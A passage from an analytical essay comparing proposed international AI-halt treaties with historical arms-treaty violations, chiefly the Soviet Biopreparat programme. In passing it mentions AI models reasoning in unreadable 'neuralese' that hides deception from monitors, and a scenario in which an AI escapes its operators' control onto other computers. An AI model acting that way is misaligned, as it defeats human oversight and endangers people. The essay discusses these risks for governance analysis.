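The 2025 proposal for a global halt from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which includes a complete draft treaty, takes the opposite approach. Its limit on training runs would stop the compute used to train new models from growing. An overhang could still develop if factories kept making chips to run existing models, but those chips would be in monitored sites.

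The draft lets a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, wording that follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The member must give twelve months' notice and, during that year, help inspectors ensure that it cannot build dangerous AI after it leaves. In particular, it must send its AI chips and the means of making them to another member, or make them unusable.

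The prohibition still applies after a country withdraws. If credible evidence shows that a former member is pursuing superintelligence, the others may take what the draft calls protective actions. They should normally try sanctions, export controls and the UN Security Council first. As a last resort, they may sabotage the project, seize its chips or use military force to destroy its hardware. The same rules apply to countries that never joined.

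A state can leave the organisation, but leaving gives it no right to do what the organisation forbids, so it cannot give notice, wait and then start racing legally. The remaining members keep their own computers, which should make them more willing to act than a betrayed party to Plan A would be.

| | Plan A | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute before a breakdown | Grows about 10,000-fold by 2040 | Grows without an agreed limit | Training runs stay under a fixed cap |
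| Response to a breakout | Both sides destroy new data centres | Rivals sabotage the project | Sanctions first, force as a last resort |
| What the responding state loses | Its own new data centres and factories | Nothing directly, but it risks retaliation | Nothing directly, but it risks retaliation |
| Position of a state that leaves | Races again from its reserve | Not applicable | Gives up its AI chips and stays under the ban |

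The weak point is that a departing state may refuse to cooperate. A government that wanted to leave in order to build superintelligence would hardly spend a year handing over the chips it needed. The other members would then have to force it to comply, and if it were the United States or China, they would be threatening a nuclear power. A superpower might also refuse to join a treaty it could never really leave. The halt has other drawbacks, which MIRI's researchers acknowledge. Countries would forgo useful AI, and the United States would give up its technological lead.

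However, if compute has not grown 100-fold during the agreement, an open breakout might take a year instead of two weeks. Governments would then have time to try sanctions and negotiation before anyone had to consider an attack.

### Pausing hardware first

As a middle course, Forethought proposes a treaty that would stop the construction of AI data centres and chip factories but let AI improve slowly through better software. This would prevent a build-up of new computing power that could rapidly speed up AI development if the treaty broke down, and a breakdown would not require anyone to destroy most of an economy.

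The main argument against this is that more compute may be a safer way to improve AI than better algorithms. With plenty of compute, a company can use very large models that reason in ordinary language, which people can read for signs of deception. Under a hardware limit, it may have to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal codes that people can't read. Extra compute also lets developers choose a safe but inefficient method over a risky, efficient one. Forethought considers this a serious drawback, but adds that researchers will have to learn to align neuralese systems eventually unless governments are prepared to ban them permanently.

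Relying on software would also help secret projects, which can copy algorithms but not data centres. To counter this, Forethought would keep frontier research more secure, favour methods that work only at very large scale, and design legal software and hardware together so that the software ran badly on anyone else's chips. Stricter security would reduce the openness that Plan A relies on to expose bad safety decisions. A hardware pause would also give up economic growth, and according to Astral Codex Ten's account of Plan A, an agreement that moves too slowly is likely to collapse.

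Forethought is unsure which path is safer but prefers to begin with software because that choice is easier to reverse. If neuralese models prove impossible to trust, governments can lift the ban and build more data centres, though this will take a while. If they begin with hardware and then discover that they can't detect a breakout quickly, they will have to destroy data centres and factories that people depend on. In Gan's model, a breakout takes less time as stocks of compute grow, which is a similar reason for caution.

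Governments could also allow some growth but stop before an explosion became faster than their response. Suppose that they need a month to detect a violation, decide and act, and that an explosion would take a year with the compute of 2030. Compute could grow about 36-fold before the two times were equal using Forethought's factor, or about 190-fold using Kokotajlo's. At Plan A's rate of construction, compute would reach those limits in spring 2032 and spring 2033, respectively. A treaty could therefore permit two or three years of building and make any further growth conditional on tests of the kill switches and monitors. Drafters would want to set the limit well below these figures, since nobody has measured either factor and better algorithms would also shorten the explosion.

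## Biopreparat: a secret programme under the Biological Weapons Convention

Plan A's exit works only if the betrayed government discovers the violation and acts on it. The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best-known case of a great power secretly violating an arms treaty on a huge scale. Foreign governments had strong grounds for suspicion after about five years, took about fifteen to learn how big the programme was, and responded mainly with private diplomacy.

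The Biological Weapons Convention grew out of President Nixon's decision on 25 November 1969 to end the US offensive biological weapons programme, which Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, calls "highly unusual and unanticipated". Britain, which had also given up its biological weapons, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, although earlier talks had always combined them with chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed this until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. Governments began signing the convention in April 1972, and it entered into force in March 1975.

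Members of the convention promise never to develop, make or keep germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. They must also destroy any such stocks they have or divert them to peaceful use. Whether a laboratory breaks the rule can depend on the purpose of its work, because much of the equipment used to make vaccines can also make weapons. The convention provides for no inspections. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The first complaint to the Council came in 2022, when Russia accused the United States of military biological work in Ukraine. The Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation.

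### How the Soviet Union decided to cheat

Historians have to reconstruct the Soviet decision from indirect evidence. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the official documents from the time are still secret and that the officers who ran the programme have never admitted what it was for. Most of what outsiders know comes from scientists in its civilian branch, and even the managers among them lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made decisions.

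The fullest history is *The Soviet biological weapons program* by Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012). It draws on interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, Communist Party papers, and declassified American and British documents, according to CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. In a journal review, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Carus (2014) calls the book important. Ludgate (2012), in *Book Review / The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, notes that the primary sources on the subject are few and often flawed.

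In Zilinskas's account, Soviet leaders chose to build a large new programme sometime between 1969 and 1971, before they signed the convention. They already had a smaller one, dating from about 1928. By the late 1960s it had achieved so little that, according to one of its scientists, the military command considered closing it. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary.

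Two men did the most to revive it. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist who advised the Politburo, the country's highest political body. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He reportedly complained that the party would never pay for ten new medicines: "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine. But nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed thought Ovchinnikov had done more than anyone to win support for the programme, and several said that weapons didn't really interest him.

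The other man was Yefim Smirnov, the general who ran the existing programme and had to defend it against colleagues who saw no use for it. Genetic engineering gave him a new argument for it. The Politburo under Leonid Brezhnev left most military questions to the defence ministry, so the General Staff, where only a few people knew that a biological programme existed, probably made the decision.

Brezhnev may also have approved the programme to reassure colleagues who disliked his efforts to improve relations with the United States. In 1971 he reportedly told the Politburo, "We communists have to string along with the capitalists for a while," and promised that large military programmes would continue in the meantime.

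Nobody in Moscow is known to have compared the value of a deal with the value of cheating, as the single government in the payoff model does. A few people with budgets and careers at stake proposed the programme, and most of those who might have objected never heard of it. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if the head of a laboratory or an intelligence agency proposed a secret project to a leader who knew little about AI, while the diplomats who negotiated the treaty believed that their country was complying with it.

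### Suspicion of the United States

Many people in the Soviet programme believed that the Americans were cheating too, even though the United States had destroyed its weapons in front of journalists. In August 1972 it also let the Soviet health minister and three other officials visit former weapons laboratories that were being turned over to cancer research. The minister complained that the visit was superficial. Officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists that American work was continuing and that the Soviet Union had to do the same.

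Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services had the information to know better but did not necessarily pass it down. Soviet military intelligence habitually exaggerated American capabilities, which helped the armed forces get money for new weapons. Officials who wanted the programme could say that the Americans had merely moved their work to universities and private companies, and a visit to an old army laboratory could not disprove this. American and Chinese officials could similarly suspect the other country's AI companies of having moved work elsewhere, even after inspectors had found nothing in the companies' declared data centres.

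The United States may have made Soviet suspicions worse. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's suggestion that US intelligence operatives spread false stories of a secret American programme after 1969. Soviet officials appear to have increased production of one weapon because they wrongly believed that the United States was doing the same. If so, the deception helped to enlarge a real threat. Governments that bluff about secret AI projects would run the same risk.

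It is hard to say how far suspicion of the United States caused the programme. Some Soviet officers may have faced a trust dilemma, meaning they would have complied if they had been sure the Americans were complying. But Ovchinnikov would still have wanted laboratories and Smirnov a command, so proof of American compliance might have changed less than it would in a pure trust dilemma.

The Soviet Union also seemed to have little to lose by cheating. This is an inference from the convention's terms, since no public Soviet document sets out the consequences that leaders expected. Exposure was unlikely because there were no inspections, and the Soviet Union could veto a UN investigation. If exposed, it would probably have faced embarrassment and perhaps lost some trade and arms agreements with the West. Soviet leaders did take the risk of exposure seriously. Zilinskas says they classified the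 biological programme more highly than the nuclear one, because only the biological one was about to become illegal.

### Organisation and cover

A top-secret order of 1971 called for a new agency, and Biopreparat began work in April 1974. Officially, it was a civilian organisation that made medicines. It employed 30,000 to 40,000 people in design offices, five main research institutes with a military purpose, and factories that could switch from civilian products to weapons in wartime. The defence ministry also ran its own laboratories, and the whole Soviet programme may have employed as many as 65,000 people.

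The cover worked well because much of it was true. By 1988 Biopreparat had at least 40 facilities in 15 cities and controlled the country's production of vaccines, antibiotics and other essential medicines. In 1974 the government had also issued an order to promote biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. Biopreparat could therefore give an ordinary reason for hiring biologists, buying equipment or putting up a building. A satellite photograph of one of its factories wouldn't show what the factory was for.

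Inside the programme, people knew only what their own work required. Anyone who needed to know more had to hold a special clearance, which very few officials had at the start. This secrecy lasted into the 1990s. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed senior Soviet planners at length about military strategy. Zilinskas searched the two resulting volumes and found neither "biology" nor "biological".

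### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 an accident at a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, released anthrax spores, which the wind carried over part of the city and several nearby villages. At least 64 people died. The laboratory belonged to the defence ministry rather than to Biopreparat, but both served the same weapons programme.

Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions publicly in 1980, but it had no right to visit the site, and the Soviet explanation was possible, since people can catch anthrax from infected animals. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons, considered the explanation plausible for years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team that went to the city and worked out where the victims had been at the time. Most had been in a narrow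 strip downwind of the military site. The team published its findings in 1994, fifteen years after the deaths.

The programme continued after the accident. Soviet officials soon closed the production plant and moved its work to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. By January 1984 the United States had formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention, in a report to Congress. US officials had reached roughly the right conclusion nearly six years before they had a witness, but they knew little about the programme's size and could prove even less.

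Other accidents gave outsiders no warning. Zilinskas describes one in 1972 at a test site in the Aral Sea, where the wind carried an infection to a passing research ship. The disease killed five people after the ship reached port, and outsiders heard about it only some thirty years later.

Similar uncertainty persists today. In October 2026 an employee of a Russian plague research institute died, and Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026) describes officials' conflicting accounts. Nothing so far connects the death with weapons, but the convention still gives foreign governments no right to inspect the institute.

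### The defectors

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. He gave Western governments their first detailed account of the agency, which showed that the programme was far larger than they had suspected. Western intelligence agencies had known since 1945 that the Soviet Union worked on biological weapons, because captured German officers had passed on what they learned from Soviet prisoners of war. The agencies had also come to suspect several military sites, but they had largely missed the civilian network.

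American officials overestimated the Soviet chemical weapons programme at about the same time as they underestimated the biological one. In the late 1970s they worried that the Soviet Union was well ahead in chemical weapons and would probably use them in a major war. According to Zilinskas, the Soviet armed forces gave chemical weapons only a minor role, and Soviet deception had made them look stronger than they were. In an AI race, overestimating a rival's secret programme could lead a government to break an agreement out of fear, while underestimating it could lead the government to trust a rival that was already cheating.

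Kanatzhan Alibekov, a colonel who had been Biopreparat's first deputy director since 1988, became the second senior witness when he moved to the United States in 1992. He took the name Ken Alibek and confirmed that the programme had been enormous. His memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), shaped much of what the public believes about it. His later work in biodefence gave him a stake in how big the threat looked, because the field gets more funding when the threat looks bigger. Historians reject some of his claims.

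Alibek suggested that the Red Army used a biological weapon near Stalingrad in 1942, but the disease he had in mind was already common in the area, and neither army's records from the time include an attack. He is more reliable on how Biopreparat was organised, which he knew at first hand and other witnesses describe similarly, than on events he only heard about.

### Private pressure, visits and an admission

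Britain and the United States kept Pasechnik's information quiet. In May 1990 their ambassadors protested privately in Moscow, and Margaret Thatcher and President George H. W. Bush pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, to open the sites. Both governments were also negotiating with Gorbachev about German reunification and nuclear weapons, and a public quarrel might have weakened him at home.

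In January 1991 a team from the two countries visited four Biopreparat sites. The hosts had had time to prepare, and the visitors found spotless production tanks and laboratories without equipment. Staff answered their questions with denials and evasions. The visit did little to reassure the team but gave it no direct proof of a weapons programme.

Gorbachev tried to end the programme, according to Leitenberg and Zilinskas, but the United States and Britain never got clear evidence that he had succeeded. The Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991. In April 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, acknowledged the programme and ordered an end to offensive work. He also admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which happened while he was head of the Communist Party in that region.

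That September the United States, Britain and Russia signed a trilateral agreement. Russia confirmed that it would end the programme, and the three countries arranged to visit one another's civilian biological sites, then military ones once they had agreed on the rules. Some civilian visits took place, but the countries did not agree on rules for the military sites, and the process had stopped by the mid-1990s. Western inspectors never entered the main military sites, where they would probably have learned the most.

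Vladimir Putin's government later withdrew the admission, again denying that an offensive programme had ever existed, and stonewalled American complaints, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*. Theriot's review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, in a US Air Force journal, quotes the book's judgement that the Russian defence ministry keeps a "residual ability to protect and maintain" the programme, "to an unknown extent".

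The US government goes further. In its annual compliance report, the State Department (2025) concludes that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it. The public evidence is largely that Russia is secretive. It files incomplete declarations and has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. Russia is also renovating a military institute that once worked on weapons. A country with only a defensive programme might do all of this, though the State Department says it has further information at a higher classification.

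The United States has imposed sanctions on Russian institutes and companies over chemical and biological weapons. The most recent sanctions covered in that report date from May 2024. The United States held no discussions with Russia on the subject that year. Fifty years after the convention entered into force, the two governments still disagree about whether Russia is complying.

The same report also covers China, which would be the other main party to an AI agreement. The State Department believes that China had an offensive biological programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, although it joined the convention in 1984. China has never acknowledged the programme, and the United States says it lacks the information to know whether China has eliminated it. An American negotiator would probably remember this if China offered to declare all its AI chips.

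Russia also makes accusations. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* reports that in May 2026 a Russian diplomat accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. The think tank adds that Germany had just failed to submit its yearly declaration for the first time in 40 years, and worries that without verification the convention is turning into "an arena for political accusations". A Russian institution has reason to present Russia as just one of several countries trading accusations, but the think tank is correct that a government that cannot prove its innocence has little defence against a false charge.

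### Comparison with hidden AI projects

The table compares the Soviet programme with two secret AI projects from the scenarios, the Chinese one under a dam in Plan A and the American military one in CFG.

| | Soviet programme | Hidden AI projects in scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 30,000 to 40,000 in Biopreparat alone | In CFG's story, only about 200 people are supposed to know |
| Physical footprint | At least 40 civilian facilities in 15 cities, plus military sites | In Plan A, one site that would draw about 500 megawatts |
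| Time hidden | About 5 years until Sverdlovsk, about 15 until a detailed account | Plan A's project needs about 14 years, while China discovers CFG's quickly |
| How rivals found out | An accident, then defectors | In Plan A, inspectors, chip records and spies would have to find it |
| What rivals did | Private protests, negotiated visits and later sanctions | In Plan A, both sides destroy each other's new data centres |
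| What the cheat gained | Weapons it is not known to have used | If the project won, possibly a decisive strategic advantage |

Biopreparat kept its full extent hidden for about as long as the project under the dam would need, even though it had to keep tens of thousands of people quiet. That weakens any argument that a project on this scale is bound to leak within a few years. One case can't give a reliable rate of exposure, but we can use it to check a guess. If informants had a 20 per cent chance of exposing Biopreparat in any year, it would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of lasting fifteen years (0.8¹⁵). At one exposure in fifteen years, or about 7 per cent a year, a ten-year AI project would have an even chance of staying secret.

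However, the first strong clue came after only five years, with the accident at Sverdlovsk. If foreign inspectors had been able to visit the laboratory once reports of the outbreak reached the West, the rate of exposure might have looked more like one in five. An AI project may produce no such clue, because a failed training run doesn't make people nearby ill. It could still have a different kind of accident, in which the AI escapes its operators' control and turns up on other people's computers, as in another of CFG's scenarios.

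A small staff would make exposure less likely. Biopreparat employed roughly 35,000 people for fifteen years, or about 525,000 person-years, before its first senior defection. At the same rate, a team of 200 working for ten years, or 2,000 person-years, would have about a 0.4 per cent chance of a defection. That estimate is too low, because most of Biopreparat's staff knew nothing worth telling. If only one in ten understood what the agency was for, the figure rises to about 4 per cent. Defecting is also easier now than it was for Soviet citizens, who could seldom travel abroad. But an agreement that relied mainly on informants would depend on a method that took fifteen years to produce a senior defector from a far larger programme.

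An undeclared AI data centre would be easier to identify as a violation than Biopreparat's buildings were. Those buildings stood in plain view but had an innocent explanation. An undeclared data centre with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have none, so inspectors would only have to find it. The AI violation most like Biopreparat would be a government running forbidden research inside a declared commercial data centre, as in the strategy that Forethought fears. The building, the chips, the electricity and most of the staff would have a legitimate purpose, and only the program running on some of the machines would break the agreement.

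Operators could also quickly destroy evidence of what those machines had been doing. Biopreparat's staff had to clean tanks and carry equipment away before the visitors came in 1991, but a data centre's operators could delete files in minutes and leave the hardware where it was. Inspectors who come by appointment would therefore learn little about past use unless they had records that the operators could not alter.

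### What the rivals did with the information

In 1989, Britain and the United States had a credible witness who gave a detailed account of the programme. Yeltsin ordered an end to it about two and a half years later, after the government that had built it had fallen for other reasons. Diplomatic pressure helped bring about the 1991 visits, but it seems to have achieved little else. If a breakout in AI could succeed within a year, a response this slow would come much too late.

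Detection accounted for only part of the delay. Once Britain and the United States knew about the programme, they protested privately because they wanted other things from Gorbachev. This supports Forethought's doubt that a betrayed government would carry out Plan A's threat, which would require it to destroy part of its own economy. Britain and the United States did not have to do that in 1989, and they still preferred to avoid a public accusation. Washington and Beijing will always have other business, such as trade or Taiwan, that an accusation could disrupt.

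The stakes were much lower, though. Soviet biological weapons were terrible, but nobody in London or Washington thought they would soon let the Soviet Union dominate the world. American and British nuclear forces deterred their use, just as they deterred a nuclear attack. A government that expected to lose its independence within months would probably not wait two and a half years. The Soviet case can't show whether it would instead resort to sabotage, an attack or a rush to build superintelligence first.

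### Cheating for a modest gain

The programme brought the Soviet Union no decisive advantage, and its clearest beneficiaries were the laboratories it funded. It is not known to have changed the outcome of any war or crisis. It could hardly deter anyone, because a government can't threaten an enemy with a weapon it denies having. Scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the planners' ideas for using the weapons included attacking the survivors of a nuclear war and offsetting China's larger population. The Soviet nuclear arsenal could already destroy the enemy in either case.

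The Soviet Union also gained little from binding the Americans, because Nixon had already ended the American programme two and a half years before anyone signed the convention. Joining a treaty in bad faith can benefit a state if the treaty holds back a rival that would otherwise have raced ahead, and one reader of Plan A expected China to join for that reason.

A great power therefore broke a treaty for two decades, at large expense, for a fairly modest gain. The condition for cheating from the discussion of Plan A shows how this can happen when being caught does the cheat little harm. Suppose again that the deal is worth 50, and that a secret programme has a 30 per cent chance of success and a 70 per cent chance of being caught. If being caught leads only to private protests and still leaves the cheat with 48, the expected loss is 1.4. Cheating is then worthwhile even if success is worth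 just 55, because the expected gain is 1.5. If being caught left the cheat with 20, as in the earlier examples, the expected loss would be 21, and success would have to be worth more than 120.

A larger prize would not necessarily produce more cheating. A possible decisive strategic advantage would increase the temptation, but it would also make rivals search harder and punish more severely. A cheat might also fear its own AI. Soviet scientists could work on germs for decades with accidents that killed dozens of people, but many AI researchers think an accident in a secret superintelligence project could kill everyone, including the leaders who ordered it. Nobody has ever broken a treaty for a prize that might be total, so we can't tell from history which of these effects would be strongest.

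### What inspections might have changed

The Soviet Union cheated on a treaty that gave no one the right to inspect. Plan A and most other serious proposals for AI agreements begin with declarations, chip counts and foreign inspectors. Biopreparat is therefore weak evidence about how often a state would cheat under such an agreement, or how long it could get away with it. It is better evidence about what happens when states sign a treaty in the hope of settling verification later.

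The case suggests where inspections would have helped most. By 1980 the United States suspected that an accident at a military site in Sverdlovsk had caused the outbreak. A short-notice visit might have settled the question within weeks, but Moscow did not answer it honestly until 1992. The inspectors who arrived in 1991 had little power, and their hosts had plenty of warning. In the trilateral process, the most important sites stayed closed. An AI agreement would need to give inspectors the right to enter undeclared and military sites quickly, and a government would have to accept such inspections on its own territory to get them on its rival's.

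The proposed AI inspections are also mostly undeveloped. Friedman points out that Plan A's own review of verification rates core work on physical inspection, reliable reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Each side would also have to trust the other's first declaration of how much compute it had. If an agreement began before the equipment was ready, its first months could look more like the Biological Weapons Convention than intended.

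Negotiators worked from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol that would have added inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected the draft. The convention's members still have no agreed way to verify compliance, more than fifty years after the first of them signed. American officials argued that the proposed visits would not catch a determined cheat but could expose the secrets of drug companies and of the country's own defensive research. This is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, and it is likely to be at least as sharp for AI, where a company's code may be worth more to a rival than anything in a vaccine factory. AI negotiators would have an advantage, though, because large numbers of advanced chips are much easier to count than germs.

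## Other hidden violations and open withdrawals from arms treaties

Biopreparat may be a misleading example, because the Biological Weapons Convention gave no one the right to inspect. Germany between the world wars, Iraq before 1991, the Soviet Union in the 1980s and, according to the United States, Russia in the 2000s all broke treaties that inspectors or satellites could monitor. Rivals usually discovered these violations sooner than they learned the extent of Biopreparat, but they were rarely able or willing to stop them quickly.

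### German rearmament under Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles, in force from 1920, limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, aircraft or poison gas. The army's leaders wanted a force that could again fight a major war. They hid weapons at home and moved much of the forbidden training to the Soviet Union, for pilots at Lipetsk from 1925 and later for tank crews near Kazan.

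Allied inspectors worked in Germany from 1920 and reported many violations, but they couldn't inspect the army's activities at Lipetsk. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* revealed the army's secret dealings with the Soviet Union, about five years after they began. Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, denounced the dealings in parliament, and the German cabinet fell. The Allies still withdrew their inspectors at the end of January 1927 because they wanted better relations with Germany.

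In March 1935 Hitler announced an air force and brought back conscription. Britain, France and Italy protested together in April. In June, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a surface fleet 35 per cent as large as the British fleet, far more than the Treaty of Versailles permitted.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. Large early-warning radars can also help guide interceptors, so the treaty allowed new ones only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. Around the end of the 1970s, the Soviet Union began building one near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia, facing northeast across its own territory. The radar would close a gap in its warning network, and building it there was cheaper than on the remote northeastern coast.

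American satellites spotted the radar in the summer of 1983. Soviet officials said it was for tracking spacecraft. In January 1984, the United States formally accused the Soviet Union of a violation, in the same report to Congress that accused it of keeping biological weapons. The United States later refused to complete a new treaty on long-range missiles while the radar stood. In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to demolish it, and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the next month that it had broken the earlier treaty.

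The Strategist's *Weakening nuclear arms control increases risks of crisis escalation* argues that rivals could sometimes reverse violations because both sides valued the agreements. That fits the Krasnoyarsk case, where Washington could withhold something Moscow wanted, although reversing the violation still took six years and a new Soviet leader.

### Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted IAEA inspections. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in June 1981, Saddam Hussein's government began a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. IAEA inspectors visited the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year, but they saw only the material and buildings that Iraq had declared. Iraqi scientists worked in secret in other buildings on the same site.

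The programme came to light because Iraq lost a war over Kuwait. The UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere, and a defector told Western governments about the enrichment work. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying away the enrichment machines while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. By then the programme was about ten years old, and estimates of how long Iraq still needed for a bomb range from months to several years. The inspectors dismantled what they found, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted stronger rules, which give it some access to undeclared sites in countries that accept them.

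The surprise also influenced later judgements. American intelligence agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, and in 2002 most of them wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding it. The United States invaded in March 2003, although UN inspectors had returned and found no evidence of a revived programme. A government that has missed one secret AI project could overreact to the next suspicious data centre in the same way.

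### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. American officials say that Russia disguised a forbidden missile, the 9M729, by testing it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and over short distances from a mobile launcher. Neither test looked illegal alone, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile that could strike much of Europe.

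Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001. According to American officials, the tests began in 2008 and looked like a possible violation by the end of 2011. The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014. Russia denied the violation. The treaty had a commission for such disputes, but Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva (2025) write in *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* that it "proved ultimately ineffective". The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

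Leaving the INF Treaty allowed the United States to build missiles similar to Russia's, but Russia kept the ones it had. Ending an agreement punishes a state only if it still wants the agreement.

### How the violations compare with Biopreparat

| Violation | Gain sought | How rivals found out | Approximate delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament | An army able to fight a major war | Inspectors, then a newspaper | 5 years for the work in the Soviet Union | Protests and new concessions |
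| Krasnoyarsk radar | Better warning of a missile attack | Satellites | 4 years | Pressure that led to demolition six years later |
| Iraqi programme | A nuclear bomb | Defeat in war, a defector and inspections | 10 years | Inspectors dismantled it |
| 9M729 missile | Mobile medium-range missiles | Intelligence on flight tests | 3 to 5 years | The US left the treaty |

Biopreparat stayed hidden for an unusually long time, but the slow response to it was typical. Only Iraq lost its forbidden programme within months of discovery, and by then a coalition had already defeated its army. Large facilities were also easier to detect. Satellite images could show a radar the size of a tower block, but not what was happening inside an ordinary building at Tuwaitha.

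A four-year delay in detection would be short enough to catch a project like the one under the dam in Plan A, which needs about fourteen years, but far too long if AI were already doing most of the research and a breakout took one year.

### Notice from Japan and the United States

When a government openly withdraws from an arms treaty, its rivals don't have to detect a violation. How much else they gain depends on how quickly that government can do what the treaty prohibited.

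The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers resented their country's lower limit. Members could leave at the end of 1936 if they gave two years' notice, and Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934.

All three countries used the two years to prepare. Japan secretly designed the *Yamato* class, the largest battleships ever built. Britain prepared its own designs and laid down two ships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the treaty lapsed. The United States had already passed a law in March 1934 to build its fleet up to the treaty limits. The *Yamato* took four years to build, so a head start of a few months was worth little. By the end of the Second World War, Japan had completed two new battleships and the United States ten, a ratio of one to five instead of the treaty's three to five.

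The outcome was still war. In 1940 Congress funded a fleet that Japan could never match, and Japanese planners knew their position would worsen every year after 1941. This was one reason Japan attacked that December, and it is close to the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe.

The United States gave Russia six months' notice that it would leave the ABM Treaty, because it wanted to build a defence against small attacks from countries such as North Korea. Russia objected but had no need to respond quickly, because the first interceptors in Alaska were not ready until 2004 and a few dozen of them could not stop thousands of Russian warheads. The two countries signed another arms treaty during the notice period. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia renounced START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

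Russia's larger response came over the next two decades. Fella and colleagues report that Russian experts believe American missile defence led Russia to develop new weapons for retaliating after a nuclear attack. Both governments could move this slowly because neither was about to lose its deterrent. If an AI treaty had a six-month notice period and allowed data centres to keep growing, a departing state might be able to finish an intelligence explosion within weeks after its withdrawal took effect.

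### North Korea's ninety days

A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice before it leaves. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice period ended. A 1994 deal froze its plutonium production for about eight years.

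That deal broke down in late 2002. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served 89 days of the 90-day notice period in 1993. The other members never agreed on whether this was valid.

In 1993 diplomats used the notice period as a deadline. Ten years later the notice period gave them almost no time, but they still had nearly four years between North Korea's expulsion of the inspectors and its first bomb test in October 2006. The Security Council passed no sanctions until that year. Earlier detection would not have removed the obstacles to acting. An attack could have led North Korea to shell Seoul, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse.

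### Iran's gradual steps

The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran kept complying for a year while European governments looked for a way to protect Iranian trade.

From May 2019 Iran announced a new step away from the deal about every sixty days, promising to reverse them all if it got its economic benefits back. In July it exceeded the limits on its enriched uranium stockpile and enrichment level. In November it restarted enrichment at Fordow, a site inside a mountain. It reached 20 per cent enrichment in January 2021, stopped allowing the deal's extra inspections in February, and reached 60 per cent in April. Enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes most of the work needed to make it weapons-grade.

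Each step gave other governments weeks or months to make an offer. The Europeans set up a payment channel that American sanctions couldn't reach, but it didn't complete its first transaction, for medical goods, until March 2020. Talks to restore the deal failed in 2022. By early 2023 an American defence official put Iran's breakout time at about twelve days, down from about a year under the deal. Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment sites in June 2025, six years after the first step, and began new strikes on Iran in February 2026.

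No single step was serious enough to start a war over, but together the steps removed almost all the margin the deal had created. They also became harder to reverse, because even if Iran had shipped its uranium abroad, its engineers would still have known how to run the better centrifuges they had been testing. An AI company that briefly exceeded a limit would likewise keep its new methods.

The case also shows that a country can comply with an agreement and still see the other side withdraw. A Chinese negotiator would want to know what would protect China if a new American president did the same.

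### How long agreements last

Plan A puts the chance that its deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 per cent, according to Friedman, who reports the figure but not the calculation behind it. If the risk were constant, it would be about 6.3 per cent a year. Plan A is no more optimistic about a complete halt, and Hamamoto quotes its view that even a well-run one "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so".

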